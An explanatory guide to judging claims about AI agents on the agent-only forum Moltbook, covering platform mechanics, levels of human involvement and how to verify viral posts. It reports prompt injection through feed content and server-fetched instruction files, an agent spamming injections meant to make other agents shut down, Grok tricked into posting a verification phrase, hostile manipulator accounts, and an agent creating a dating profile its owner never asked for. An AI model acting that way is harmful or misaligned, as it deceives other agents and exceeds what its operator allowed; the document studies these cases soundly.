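# How to judge claims about what AI agents do on agent-only social platforms

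## How agent-only platforms work and where humans come in

An agent-only platform is a social site whose rules allow only AI agents to post, comment and vote, while humans may read. The best known is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Its accounts post in topic communities called submolts, reply in threads and vote posts up or down. Within days, readers were citing posts as evidence that machines had founded a religion, were conspiring against people or had become conscious. Others answered that people had written the posts or told the agents what to write.

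An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, and it generates text in response to the text it receives. A chatbot only replies to each message, while an agent has additional software around the model that can run commands, open files, contact websites and start work on a timer. An agent can therefore post while its owner is asleep.

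An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. Operators differ widely in how much of a post they decide. One may type it word for word, while another may have done nothing since installing the agent. Most arguments about Moltbook depend on how much the operator was involved, but readers cannot tell because the published post looks the same in both cases.

### Moltbook from its launch to late 2026

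Schlicht had an AI assistant write the site's code. He wanted his own agent to do more than answer email and pictured a place where bots could spend spare time "with their own kind", according to Huamani (2026) in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. On 30 January, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the site in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, its home page listed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments, so at least nine in ten accounts had not yet started a thread. By 5 February, the site's count of registered agents had passed 1.6 million, and accounts had published the five tenets of a religion named Crustafarianism and calls to overthrow humans.

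On 31 January, 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of the agents and post as them. The security company Wiz had independently found the same flaw, which it explains in *Hacking Moltbook*. The code that every visitor's browser downloaded from Moltbook contained a database key. Such a key is normally harmless because the database has rules limiting what each visitor can read or change, but Moltbook had not set those rules. Anyone who found the key could rewrite posts and read 1.5 million agents' credentials, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages.

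Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first repair, at 23:29, closed the tables that held credentials, but outsiders could still edit live posts until 00:44, and the last repair came at 01:00. Moltbook went offline for a time and reset every agent's key, so stolen copies stopped working. The reset did not reveal who had used the security hole earlier, and the exposure happened in the same week that Moltbook drew most of its attention.

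Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported that Meta was hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, a month after OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, who created the software that most Moltbook agents run on. In a statement printed in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised the founders' way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory" but did not mention anything the agents had posted.

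Moltbook is still running under Meta. On 6 June 2026 the site reported 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 were "human-verified", meaning that a person had claimed the account. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, last revised 7 October) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

Other sites for agents exist, but little information about them is available. ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026) announced one named The Collectives in October, but the notice is an AI-generated summary and is useful mainly as a lead. 張's Chinese-language article *AI代理2026社交網絡* (2026) describes pcell.si, where 135 active agents had logged 3,157 statements and 7,502 peer reviews. The article presents pcell.si as a controlled sandbox, which makes it closer to a laboratory than to a public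 forum. It also dates Moltbook's launch to June, which is a reason to check its other figures before relying on them.

### Installing an agent and giving it a character

A Moltbook post usually begins with someone installing OpenClaw on their own computer. OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is Steinberger's free agent software. The operator gives it instructions through a messaging app such as Signal or Discord. OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so it sends text to an outside model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and acts on the response.

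*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook's first 40 days, describes three main parts of OpenClaw. A gateway manages the connections and runs the tools. Each skill is a text file that explains how to do one kind of task. The heartbeat is a timer that starts the agent at set intervals to work through a list of recurring jobs.

The operator can also write a persona file (usually SOUL.md in OpenClaw) that sets the agent's character and aims. The software gives this file to the model as background. According to Huamani, users typically give their agents simple personality traits, but an operator can go much further. If the file describes the agent as the prophet of a lobster god, the account will produce sermons on a schedule without the operator dictating any of them. People who read the sermons on Moltbook can see the account's name and short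 profile, but not the persona file.

### Joining the platform

To sign an agent up, its operator sends it a link to skill.md and tells it to follow the directions there. Skill.md is an instruction file, a text file that the platform writes for agents to fetch and follow. It contains ready-made commands for registering an account, reading the feed, posting, commenting and founding new submolts.

The commands go to Moltbook's API (application programming interface). An API is a set of addresses where a site accepts requests from programs in a fixed format, instead of through the buttons and forms a person would use. An agent can register with one request, and Moltbook then issues it a key, which Okta's *Agents run amok* describes as the credential that lets it start posting. The key works like a password, and the agent's software attaches it to each later request. The agent also sends a claim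 link to its operator, who confirms ownership by email and by a public post on X.

Claiming an account ties it to a person with an X profile, but is not evidence that a language model writes its posts. When Wiz looked, Moltbook couldn't tell an agent from a human with a script, and it didn't limit how fast anyone could register. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Wiz's Gal Nagli said he could register a million agents in minutes. A single operator can therefore run many accounts with one script, and Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents registered at the time. Such a script may call a language model for each post, or it may fill in a template without using a model.

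### The timer and the instruction file

Once the agent has joined, skill.md directs it to add Moltbook to its heartbeat list. The entry that Willison copied on 30 January called for a visit every four hours or more, and Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes a few days later. On each visit the agent downloads a second instruction file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows its steps. The agent checks the feed and may comment or write a post.

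Agents can post by themselves in the sense that the heartbeat timer can produce a post without any human having asked for it that day. But the operator can also message the agent from a phone at any time and tell it to post about a subject or to post an exact text. Those posts appear under the same account name as the ones the heartbeat produces.

The platform's staff are another human influence that is easy to overlook. They write the instruction files, and each agent receives a new version at its next visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote an instruction from the files to "be the friend who shows up", and they found that posting volume shifted when the files changed. An account that turns up cheerfully every half hour may be following that advice. Willison quickly noted the security risk that whoever controls Moltbook's server, including an intruder, can send instructions to every agent that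 fetches the file.

### Writing the text

When the agent writes a post, its software sends the model text that can include the persona file, the platform's instructions, recent posts from the feed and the operator's messages. The model generates the post from all of this text. When the text includes other people's posts, someone with no connection to the operator can steer what the agent does next through prompt injection. They plant an instruction inside ordinary content, and the model treats it as an order when it reads that content.

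A model's training also affects what an agent posts. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told Huamani that models have learned from Reddit posts and from science fiction about AI. He said that an agent asked to post something on Moltbook will produce what looks like a Reddit comment with AI tropes attached. If he is right, the setting is enough to prompt a post about machine consciousness, even if no human wrote it and the agent has no inner life.

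In *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described how much humans might direct what agents post. An operator might tell the agent to post about whatever it wants, give it a topic, or supply the finished text. Alexander argued that humans could not have dictated everything, because too many comments arrived too quickly for people to have written them all. He also had his own agent take part, and its comments resembled the rest.

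Both points are sound but limited. The argument from speed shows that people could not have typed everything on the site by hand. It does not rule out scripts, and a person could still have typed any single post in a minute. The German broadcaster DW missed this distinction when it summarised Alexander as saying that none of the posts could be verbatim human text. He had written only that not all of them could be.

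### Publishing it

To publish, the agent's software sends the API a request containing the key, the name of a submolt, a title and the text. If the key is valid, the server accepts the post. The request includes no record of how the text was produced.

A human can send the same request without an agent. Wiz showed that an ordinary web request was enough to post under an agent's name, and in early February the Wired journalist Reece Rogers got onto the site by copying the commands meant for agents. Moltbook has since added a puzzle intended to keep humans out, but a person can use a language model to solve it.

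Anyone who has an agent's API key can post as that agent. During the database exposure, an outsider could have posted as any agent on the site, including the best-known ones, without the operator's knowledge. Outsiders could also change existing posts, and Wiz tested this by replacing the title and body of one. A post from that period may therefore differ from what its account first published, even if an agent wrote the original. Resetting the keys ended that leak, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found API keys and login tokens in material that accounts had posted themselves. Some of these may not belong to Moltbook accounts, but credentials clearly continued to leak.

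### What the first reactions disputed

Elon Musk called Moltbook's launch the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, first described it as "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. "Takeoff" is the moment when AI progress starts to accelerate uncontrollably. He later called Moltbook a "dumpster fire". Willison found it the most interesting place on the internet and in the same piece called much of its content "science fiction slop". He saw no conflict, because he was interested in what people were now letting agents do, and some posts held useful technical advice.

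MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "AI theater". According to Business Today (2026), the magazine found that a human pretending to be a bot had written a post, shared by Karpathy, that called for private spaces where humans could not watch. In the magazine's article, Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai said that nothing happens on Moltbook "without explicit human direction". The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the article with approval in *On Moltbook* (2026). The technologist Azeem Azhar, quoted by DW, took the opposite view. He wrote that communities and norms were forming there, and that "None of this was scripted."

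Neither statement fits how the platform works. Greyling is right about the setup, since a human installs the agent, gives it a character and claims the account. But the heartbeat then produces posts that nobody requested, and agents sometimes go beyond what their operators had in mind. In February, the computer science student Jack Luo discovered that his OpenClaw agent, which he had told to explore agent platforms, had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening matches. Azhar overlooks the instruction files, which come close to scripting when agents visit and what they do there, though not what they write.

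Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, was more cautious. He told Huamani that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics chosen by humans. This is consistent with every step above, but Stewart did not estimate the proportions, and we cannot determine them just from knowing how the platforms work.

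## Stating exactly what is being claimed

Stewart was describing Moltbook as a whole, but most claims concern something narrower. News reports announced that agents had founded a religion, and Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, wrote that agents "spontaneously develop" governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. A sentence such as "agents founded a religion" combines five claims:

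- Existence: the posts exist.
- Authorship: agents produced them without a human deciding the content.
- Prevalence: many agents did so.
- Cause: a stated cause explains the behaviour.
- Generalisation: the behaviour shows something about AI systems in general.

Evidence for one claim often has no bearing on the others, so it helps to write them out before checking anything.

### What would support or refute each claim

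Here, a post exists if it appeared on the platform under the named account with the quoted text. A copy from the site or an independent archive supports the claim. A complete archive that lacks the post counts against the claim, although the account may have deleted the post before anyone archived it. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that Harlan Stewart traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never been on the platform. The religion passes this check because Li's collection of 226,938 posts includes an announcement from 29 January that "The Church of Molt is open."

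Whether a few such posts amount to a religion depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues' own abstract describes interaction on the site as "structurally hollow", which is hard to reconcile with "organized religion". Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, show how to set a definition before counting, in their case for posts that make a "strong identity claim". Such a post must speak for AI agents as a group and do at least two of three further things: claim that agents share a situation, set them apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or say what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do. Even with this written rule, a second language model confirmed only 19 of 50 posts that the first had counted. People who use "religion" without one will probably disagree more.

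The best evidence of authorship is a software log of everything the agent's model received before it wrote, including the persona file and the operator's messages. A message that asked for a church or supplied its tenets would refute the claim. The account's name does not show who composed the text, and style is weak evidence. Li argues that the church's absurd humour and its exact count of vacant prophet seats (63) suggest human composition, but language models also write absurd jokes and invent exact numbers.

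A claim that some kind of content is prevalent needs both a count and a total. It holds if a large share of independently run accounts posted the material, and fails if a handful of accounts wrote most of it. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of adversarial content on Moltbook, treats how common the content is and how concentrated it is as separate questions. In 15 days of posts from April and May, Cha and Kim found that only 26 of the 227 authors in their main analysis had made any strong identity claim, and that two authors had written 44% of those claims. "Moltbook's agents see themselves as a group" would be a poor summary of that result. The religion was also a small part of the site. Li's keyword search matched 0.51% of content before the shutdown, and some of those matches may have been posts making fun of the church, because "prophet" was one of the keywords.

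Zhang and colleagues make a causal claim when they use the word "spontaneously", since it rules out a request, a persona file or a suggestion from the platform as the cause. A researcher can test a causal claim by changing the suspected cause, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the behaviour continues without the supposed cause, the claim fails. A rival explanation also weakens the claim, such as one from Scott Alexander reported in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. He points out that Claude, the model behind many of the agents, has a documented tendency to drift into talk of consciousness when it converses with copies of itself. The subject could therefore have become popular on Moltbook even if nothing on the site inspired it.

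A claim that a behaviour generalises requires evidence of the same behaviour in other models, under other operators and on other platforms. The claim fails if the behaviour disappears when someone swaps the model or removes one instruction file. Dhruv Batra, who worked on a 2017 Meta chatbot experiment that drew a similar public reaction, told Fortune (2026) that people keep reading intention into things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". His warning is fair, but a behaviour with a mechanistic explanation can still generalise. If Claude's training produces the talk of consciousness, the same talk should appear wherever Claude agents converse.

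A claim that agents *can* do something requires much less evidence. One well-documented case is enough, such as Jack Luo's agent making him a dating profile.

### Five levels of human involvement

Some human is involved with every agent, so a claim about authorship has to include how much that person decided. Most posts fit one of five levels of human control.

| Level | What the human did | What the model decided |
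|---|---|---|
| Typed | Wrote the text and published it directly | Nothing |
| Dictated | Gave the agent the exact text to post | Nothing, unless it changed the wording |
| Topic requested | Asked for a post on a subject | The wording and the argument |
| Persona set | Gave the agent a character or aim and left the rest to it | The wording, the subject within that character, and usually whether to post |
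| Installed only | Set the agent up and gave it no character or aim | The wording, the subject and whether to post |

When an operator dictates a post to an agent, their chat keeps a record of it. A person can also bypass the agent by typing a post and sending it straight to the API, which leaves no record in that chat.

A level describes one post and may not fit the rest of the account. The same operator can leave an agent alone for a week and then dictate a single message. The interviewers in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of people who run Moltbook agents, allowed for this by asking each person to describe the last few times their agent had posted. They asked separately whether the person had changed how they guided it over time. Asking only "Is your agent autonomous?" would have produced one answer for posts made in quite different ways.

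A person who only installs an agent still influences it. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and found that, on many features, the agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly selected users. Owners may have written instructions that produced the likeness. The agents may also have picked up their owners' language and preferences from everyday work and from files on the owners' computers. The association alone does not show which of these happened, or whether some unmeasured factor affected both owner and agent.

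Moltbook's skill.md suggested that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life". When an agent follows this suggestion, a human has proposed the subject even if the agent's operator decided nothing. The five levels describe the operator's part, so a researcher should separately note suggestions from the platform or from a stranger's prompt injection.

### Hard cases

An agent may post hostile messages because its persona file contains instructions to be hostile. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, names "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the most prolific manipulators on Moltbook. The researcher Michael Riegler says in it that such agents "were instructed to have this behaviour." If he is right, it is true that agents posted hostile messages but false that they turned against humans. The same article states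 that agents established their own religion, but does not mention that their persona files could have contained instructions to do that too.

The test is whether the human decided the specific feature of the agent's behavior that the claim is about. An order to be hostile explains an agent's hostility, but it doesn't explain why the agent also formed an alliance with another account if nothing in its instructions concerned alliances.

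The same test works on an agent instructed to be independent. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints the rules for Drifter, an agent the researchers built. They gave it "FULL autonomy", told it not to wait for human input, and said it was "better to engage than stay silent." The rules left the choice of topics to Drifter, so we can learn something from its topics about what the model does when nobody picks a subject. Its eagerness to post isn't evidence of how readily the model would post without such instructions, because the researchers asked for it.

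A bare order to post is harder to classify. Ethan Mollick's example in Huamani's report was "Go post something on Moltbook". The human decides that a post will appear and when, but does not choose a subject, so the case falls between "topic requested" and "persona set". A record should list timing separately from content, because a method that detects human timing would flag this post even though the model chose everything in it.

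An operator can also shape an account by deleting posts. Suppose an agent writes 300 posts unprompted, and three are striking. If the operator deletes the other 297, visitors see only striking posts. The deletions don't change how much human involvement each remaining post had, but they make visitors overestimate how often the agent writes like this. People who share only the most startling screenshots create the same false impression without touching the account.

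An operator might instead choose before publication, having the agent produce drafts until one mentions a god and then publishing that one. If each draft independently has a 1% chance of mentioning a god, the chance that at least one does is 63% for 100 drafts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% for 300. The operator has chosen the subject, even without writing any of the post, so it belongs under "topic requested".

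Sometimes the text leaves several levels open. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, written after the site's first weekend, Scott Alexander read one episode as excessive loyalty by an agent to its user, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering." Such loyalty could come from the agent's persona or from what it had learned about its user, while puppeteering would mean that the user had dictated posts or requested topics. Without further evidence, the record should include all of these possibilities.

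### The dispute over "genuine" agent behaviour

People who argue about whether Moltbook shows "genuine" agent behaviour may agree on what happened but disagree about what "genuine" means. On one view, behaviour isn't genuine if a human prompted it. Li takes this view in trying to separate "genuinely autonomous AI behavior" from human performance through agents, but he accepts agents with persona files as autonomous if they keep to their own schedule. Riegler, by contrast, does not credit agents with behaviour that their instructions ordered. If, as Greyling remarks, nothing happens without explicit human direction, then no posts are autonomous. Anyone who holds the strict view has to say how much human influence counts as prompting.

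The other view starts from the fact that someone configures every agent, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree, as engineers have long done. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces autonomy scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels now used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three bases for a scale: how well the agent performs tasks, the role it takes towards the user, and the role the user takes towards it.

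*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement" and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, which here means someone who directs the work while the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only to permit certain risky actions, and an observer can only monitor.

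A Moltbook agent that posts on its heartbeat while its owner only watches is at or near the observer level. The scale measures how involved the user is while the agent runs, and it was not built to show who thought of the subject. An agent that preaches a lobster religion can therefore be highly autonomous in this sense even if its owner wrote the entire creed into its persona file.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Evidence that an agent posted unsupervised therefore doesn't show that it meant what it posted.

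The choice of definition can greatly change the numbers. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile statements that 15–20% of active posters in Moltbook's first 12 days had some human steering. It calls the majority "fully autonomous", although their personas were configurable. Of the accounts he could assess over almost the same period, Li classed 54.8% as human-influenced, based on how irregular their posting times were. The samples also differed, so the gap does not show that either study miscounted.

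The strict view suits questions about origins, such as whether agents would invent a religion unprompted. For questions about harm and control, a view that allows for degrees is more useful. An agent that tricks others into revealing passwords does the same damage whether or not its persona file told it to, and anyone designing safeguards needs to know when a human could have stopped it. An answer to one kind of question doesn't settle the other. "Most agents run unsupervised" can be true even if agents didn't invent a religion by themselves, and Riegler's explanation of the hostile accounts does not make them harmless.

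### Who has to prove what

Anyone who claims that "an agent did this by itself" or that "a human was behind it" has to support the claim, because Moltbook's design allows both. Site-wide percentages don't show which is true of a particular post. If humans had prompted 55% of posts, someone who said a human was behind every post would be wrong about the other 45%.

"Cannot be determined" is therefore a permitted finding. The Network Contagion Research Institute, a US group that studies online manipulation, reached it in *Flash Brief: Emergent Adversarial and Coordinated Behavior on MOLTBOOK* (2026), which analysed about 47,000 posts from the site's first three days. According to Li, the institute concluded that attribution between human and AI authors was "fundamentally ambiguous", and that humans could influence content through several channels that the platform's design could not block.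 The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* also describes ambiguous identities, and blames weak verification and mishandled keys. Those are faults in one platform, and a better design could reduce them.

Li objects that the Network Contagion Research Institute "treated the difficulty as a conclusion rather than a challenge to be solved". He argues that researchers can solve the problem with the right signals, chiefly the regularity of an account's posting times. He is right that evidence beyond the text can make one origin more likely than another, but his results are closer to the institute's verdict than he implies. Of 55,932 accounts, 46,094 had posted too seldom for him to classify, and he placed 29.9% of the rest in an ambiguous middle group. He could therefore assign only about 12% of all accounts to either side. He also had no posts of known origin to check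 those assignments against.

The assignments also depended on the method. An earlier version of the analysis, which Euronews (2026) reported on 12 February, put 27% of accounts in the regular group and 37% in the irregular one. After Li lengthened the period and left out comment times, the figures became 15.3% and 54.8%.

His rules for viral themes also lean towards one answer. A theme counts as "likely human-seeded" if the first account to post it had irregular timing, or if the theme's share of content fell by more than half after the February shutdown. The only other verdicts are "platform-suggested" and "mixed", so no theme can be credited to agents. A balanced set of verdicts would include agent origin. It would also separate "undetermined", for themes with too little evidence, from "mixed", for themes with evidence that both humans and agents contributed.

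A verdict of "undetermined" is most useful when it comes with a reason. Cha and Kim state that they cannot verify that every account is non-human, and they limit their claims to the text. They add that a few busy accounts with suitable prompts or training would produce the same data as accounts deliberately promoting a cause. The Crustafarianism posts exist, but their authorship remains undetermined. Li found that the founding account posted irregularly, which is some evidence of human involvement. It does not show whether a person dictated the announcement, asked for it or only activated the agent. If the operator kept a log of what the agent's model received on 29 January, that log could settle the question.

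## Checking a viral post

Most people see a Moltbook post only as a screenshot on X or in a news story. Harlan Stewart traced the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed "a post that doesn't exist", he wrote on X, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot*. Anyone can repeat his lookups with a browser, but a full check takes more steps, some of which require the operator's cooperation.

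### Finding the post and archiving it

A reader can start by searching Moltbook for a distinctive phrase from the screenshot, then for the account and the submolt. If the post is there, it helps to save it at once in a public web archive and note its address, account, publication time, votes and the time of capture, because posts can change or disappear. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* describes a thread titled "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" that has since vanished from the site, and outsiders could rewrite any post while the database was open. An archived copy proves only what the post contained when it was captured, so a copy made in February can't establish the original wording of a post from January.

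If the search finds nothing, someone may have invented the post, or the account may have deleted it. A reader can ask whoever shared the screenshot for the post's address, open the account's page, and look for replies that quote the missing text. Several research teams copied Moltbook's posts in its first weeks, so their datasets are worth searching too. If all of this fails, it is accurate to report that no trace of the post was found, but calling it fake requires more evidence, such as an account name that nobody ever registered.

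### Matching the screenshot to the post

A reader can check a screenshot against the original post by comparing the text word by word, the account name letter by letter, and the times. The name needs a close check because an impersonator can register one that differs by a single character. It also helps to read the whole thread, because a cropped screenshot can leave out the line that shows an agent was joking or answering a request.

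The claims in the post also need checking. The Hans India's *Moltbook’s ‘AI Uprising’ Buzz Debunked* reports on a bot that claimed to have locked its owner out of his accounts. The bot's proof was a Yahoo screenshot that had circulated for years. Another bot claimed to have taken over a credit card, but the card number was invalid.

These checks show that the events did not happen as described, but they don't show that a human wrote the posts, because language models also make things up. In his second essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes an agent that thanked another for a new workflow and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs, although agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks. Alexander took the author to be an agent and concluded that it had invented the story.

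### Reading the account's history

A single post doesn't show whether it is typical of its account. Readers can check by reading everything the account has published, from the beginning, and looking for a fixed character, a recurring subject, repeated links or a sudden change of style. For example, an account called Captain Clawd talks like a pirate, which suggests that its persona file specifies a pirate character. The timing of posts can also be informative, but analyzing it requires a separate method.

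Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known early accounts, ran a long campaign for encrypted messages between agents, and Alexander found that the account's own human had built the messaging app it recommended. The account's history matters because someone who saw only a screenshot of one of these posts could mistake it for a sudden wish for secrecy.

### Identifying the operator and what they gain

An operator claims an agent through a public post on X, so the Moltbook account usually leads to a person. A reader can then search that person's profile and websites for a product, a crypto token or an audience that the viral post would help. For example, an agent named Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, by far the most on the site. A crypto coin of the same name then had a listed value of $4.35 million, a figure Alexander assumed was false. He also argued that Moltbook had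 fewer agents than the post had upvotes. The site was by then claiming 1.5 million agents, but one person could register thousands of them, so neither the upvote count nor the agent count shows that many separate agents liked the post.

An agent's link to an X account can mislead readers about who controls the agent. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who tested Moltbook's security, tricked xAI's chatbot Grok into posting a verification phrase on X, which gave him a verified Moltbook account called Grok-1 (Field, 2026, *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, The Verge). Verification showed that Grok's X account had posted the phrase, but O'Reilly controlled the agent.

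A commercial interest is a reason to check a post more closely, but it doesn't prove that a human wrote it. Someone who sells a messaging app might dictate a post about private messages or put the app in the agent's persona file. The agent might also mention the app unprompted because it works on the app's code all day. Stewart's finding about the two marketing accounts fits all three explanations. He was careful about this with Field, suggesting that humans seemed to have written or at least directed the posts.

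### Asking the operator

Someone checking a viral post can ask the agent's operator for the instruction that came before the post, the persona file as it stood that day, and the log of everything the model received. These should be the original files, since an operator can fake a screenshot of a chat as easily as anyone can fake one of a post. The checker can also ask whether the operator discarded drafts or deleted other posts.

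Sometimes asking is enough to confirm that an agent was involved. Marginal Revolution's *My Free Press column on Moltbook* (2026) mentions a bot that wrote to the columnist looking for work. The bot's owner apologised and gave a full explanation, and the columnist now calls the story verified. The column doesn't include the explanation, so readers can't tell how much of the letter the owner had asked for.

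An operator's word is weak evidence when nothing supports it. The operator rk, whose agent founded Crustafarianism, said it happened "while I slept". That can be true even if the persona file told the agent to found a religion. Another operator, Waldemar, said his agent had gone rogue and started spamming the site with prompt injections meant to make other agents shut themselves down. Alexander doubted both men but admitted he had no conclusive evidence.

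A person's confession to faking a post needs the same scrutiny. Peter Girnus, an American product manager, wrote on X that he had posed as an agent and written one of Moltbook's most viral posts. Desmarais's *AI or human?* identifies it as a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* connects his confession to a different text, which Andrej Karpathy shared, about a space where humans could not read agents' messages. Neither article reports any proof that Girnus controlled the account. A reporter could have asked him to post an agreed phrase from the account. That would have shown that he controlled it at the time of the request, but not that he had typed the manifesto.

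Asking the agent instead of the operator doesn't help. When Alexander asked his own agent whether its posts were sincere or imitation, it answered that they were "some mixture". He pointed out that nobody knows how to interpret that answer either.

### Finding a second source

A second source is useful if it would not exist were the first one false. In his first essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubted a story that an agent named Emma told about an event from the previous year, because the agent's software had come out only at the end of December. He then found a Reddit comment from eight months earlier in which a human told the same story and called the assistant Emma. The comment is good evidence that the story was not invented for Moltbook, but it does not explain how the agent knew the story. Alexander wondered whether the human had suggested the post.

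News articles often repeat an earlier finding in a way that looks like independent confirmation. 9to5Mac wrote that O'Reilly "agrees" with Stewart's finding, but its source, Field's report, says that O'Reilly suspected humans were behind the most viral posts and had not investigated. He also told Field that the human share was "close to impossible to measure". NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* repeats that some of the screenshots about private communication were fabricated or promotional, without naming who checked them. A reader who counted these articles as separate findings would have counted Stewart's three screenshots several times.

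### What the best-known exposures established

Stewart checked three screenshots on one subject, choosing them because they were the most viral. His check showed that they were poor evidence of agents plotting in secret. It doesn't show how much of Moltbook is fake, although his message on X began with the broader claim that "a lot" of it was.

Reece Rogers of Wired got onto the site as an agent called ReeceMolty. This shows that a person could get in, but not how many others had.

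Nagli's evidence was also about what was possible. On X he reminded readers that they could "literally post anything" through Moltbook's API. NDTV reports that he also argued that several widely shared conversations were not autonomous, but open access alone isn't enough evidence for that. Nagli told Huamani that nobody can verify whether a post was made by an agent or by a person posing as one, and this includes the posts he thinks are human. To attribute a particular conversation to a person, he would need evidence about that conversation. Daily Dot describes a case with this kind of evidence, in which an X user published screenshots of directing a bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". The user concluded that humans were posting everything on Moltbook, but a single example isn't enough to establish that.

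People who say The Verge found human-made posts usually cite Field's article. Its evidence about viral posts comes from Stewart, and it adds O'Reilly's account of the Grok impersonation.

News outlets have given several explanations of the post that Karpathy shared, and they don't fit together well. Business Today relayed MIT Technology Review's finding that a human posing as a bot had written it. Platformer reported that the screenshots Karpathy quoted were fake, and Complex's explanation involved Girnus. Calling a post "fake" is too vague, because the word could mean that a human typed it into the site or that someone fabricated a screenshot of a post that was never there. Anyone who debunks a post should publish its address or report that they searched for it and couldn't find it.

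### Why startling posts were bound to appear

Even if a post passes every check, and an agent really did call for a secret language without any human asking for it, the post may still be very unusual. If agents publish 43,000 posts a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being such a call, an average of 4.3 will appear each day, and at least one will appear on 98.6% of days (1 − 0.9999⁴³⁰⁰⁰). Even a type of post with a one-in-a-million chance would have a 72% chance of appearing within a month.

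If agents were ten times as likely to write such calls, at 1 in 1,000 posts, one would appear practically every day. A person who sees one today has therefore learned almost nothing about which rate is correct, because a sighting was nearly certain either way. This conclusion doesn't depend heavily on volume. Moltbook averaged about 25,000 posts a day in its first four days, by Alexander's count, and at that volume a 1-in-10,000 post would still appear on 92% of days.

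The calculation assumes that posts are independent, which is not quite true. Kahn explains that a post about robot consciousness becomes part of the text that other agents read and triggers more posts like it (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026). These posts therefore cluster, so some days would have none and others dozens. Ten calls for a secret language on one afternoon may be a single idea and nine replies to it.

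Startling posts pass through filters before most people see them. Agents and scripts vote on the site, people choose what to share on X, and editors choose what to report. On 31 January, Fortune (2026) wrote that a post calling for private spaces had raised alarm about agents conspiring to go rogue. Three days later in the same magazine, Kahn collected headlines such posts had produced, including one about a "total purge" of humanity.

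Suppose each of the three filters is 20 times as likely to pass a startling post as an ordinary one. Together, they would multiply the odds that a post is startling by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, raising them from 1:9,999 to 8,000:9,999. Startling posts would then make up about 44% of the posts that reach newspaper readers, compared with 0.01% of the posts on the site. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, and votes may have been a weaker filter. When Alexander wrote his first essay, the site's most upvoted post described an ordinary coding task that an agent had handled well.

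Selection also changes who is likely to have written the posts people see. If humans direct 10% of all posts, and a human-directed post is 20 times as likely to be startling as any other post, humans direct 69% of the startling ones. So Alexander could believe that agents wrote most of Moltbook and still warn that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human.

*Humans can post on Moltbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that people wrote two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts on Moltbook, including 54 of the 93 flagged as seeking power. By the same estimates, agents wrote the other 39, and their popular posts were about 1.4 times as likely to be flagged as the human ones. The LessWrong post doesn't explain how human writing was distinguished from machine writing, so these figures need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

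### What a single case can prove

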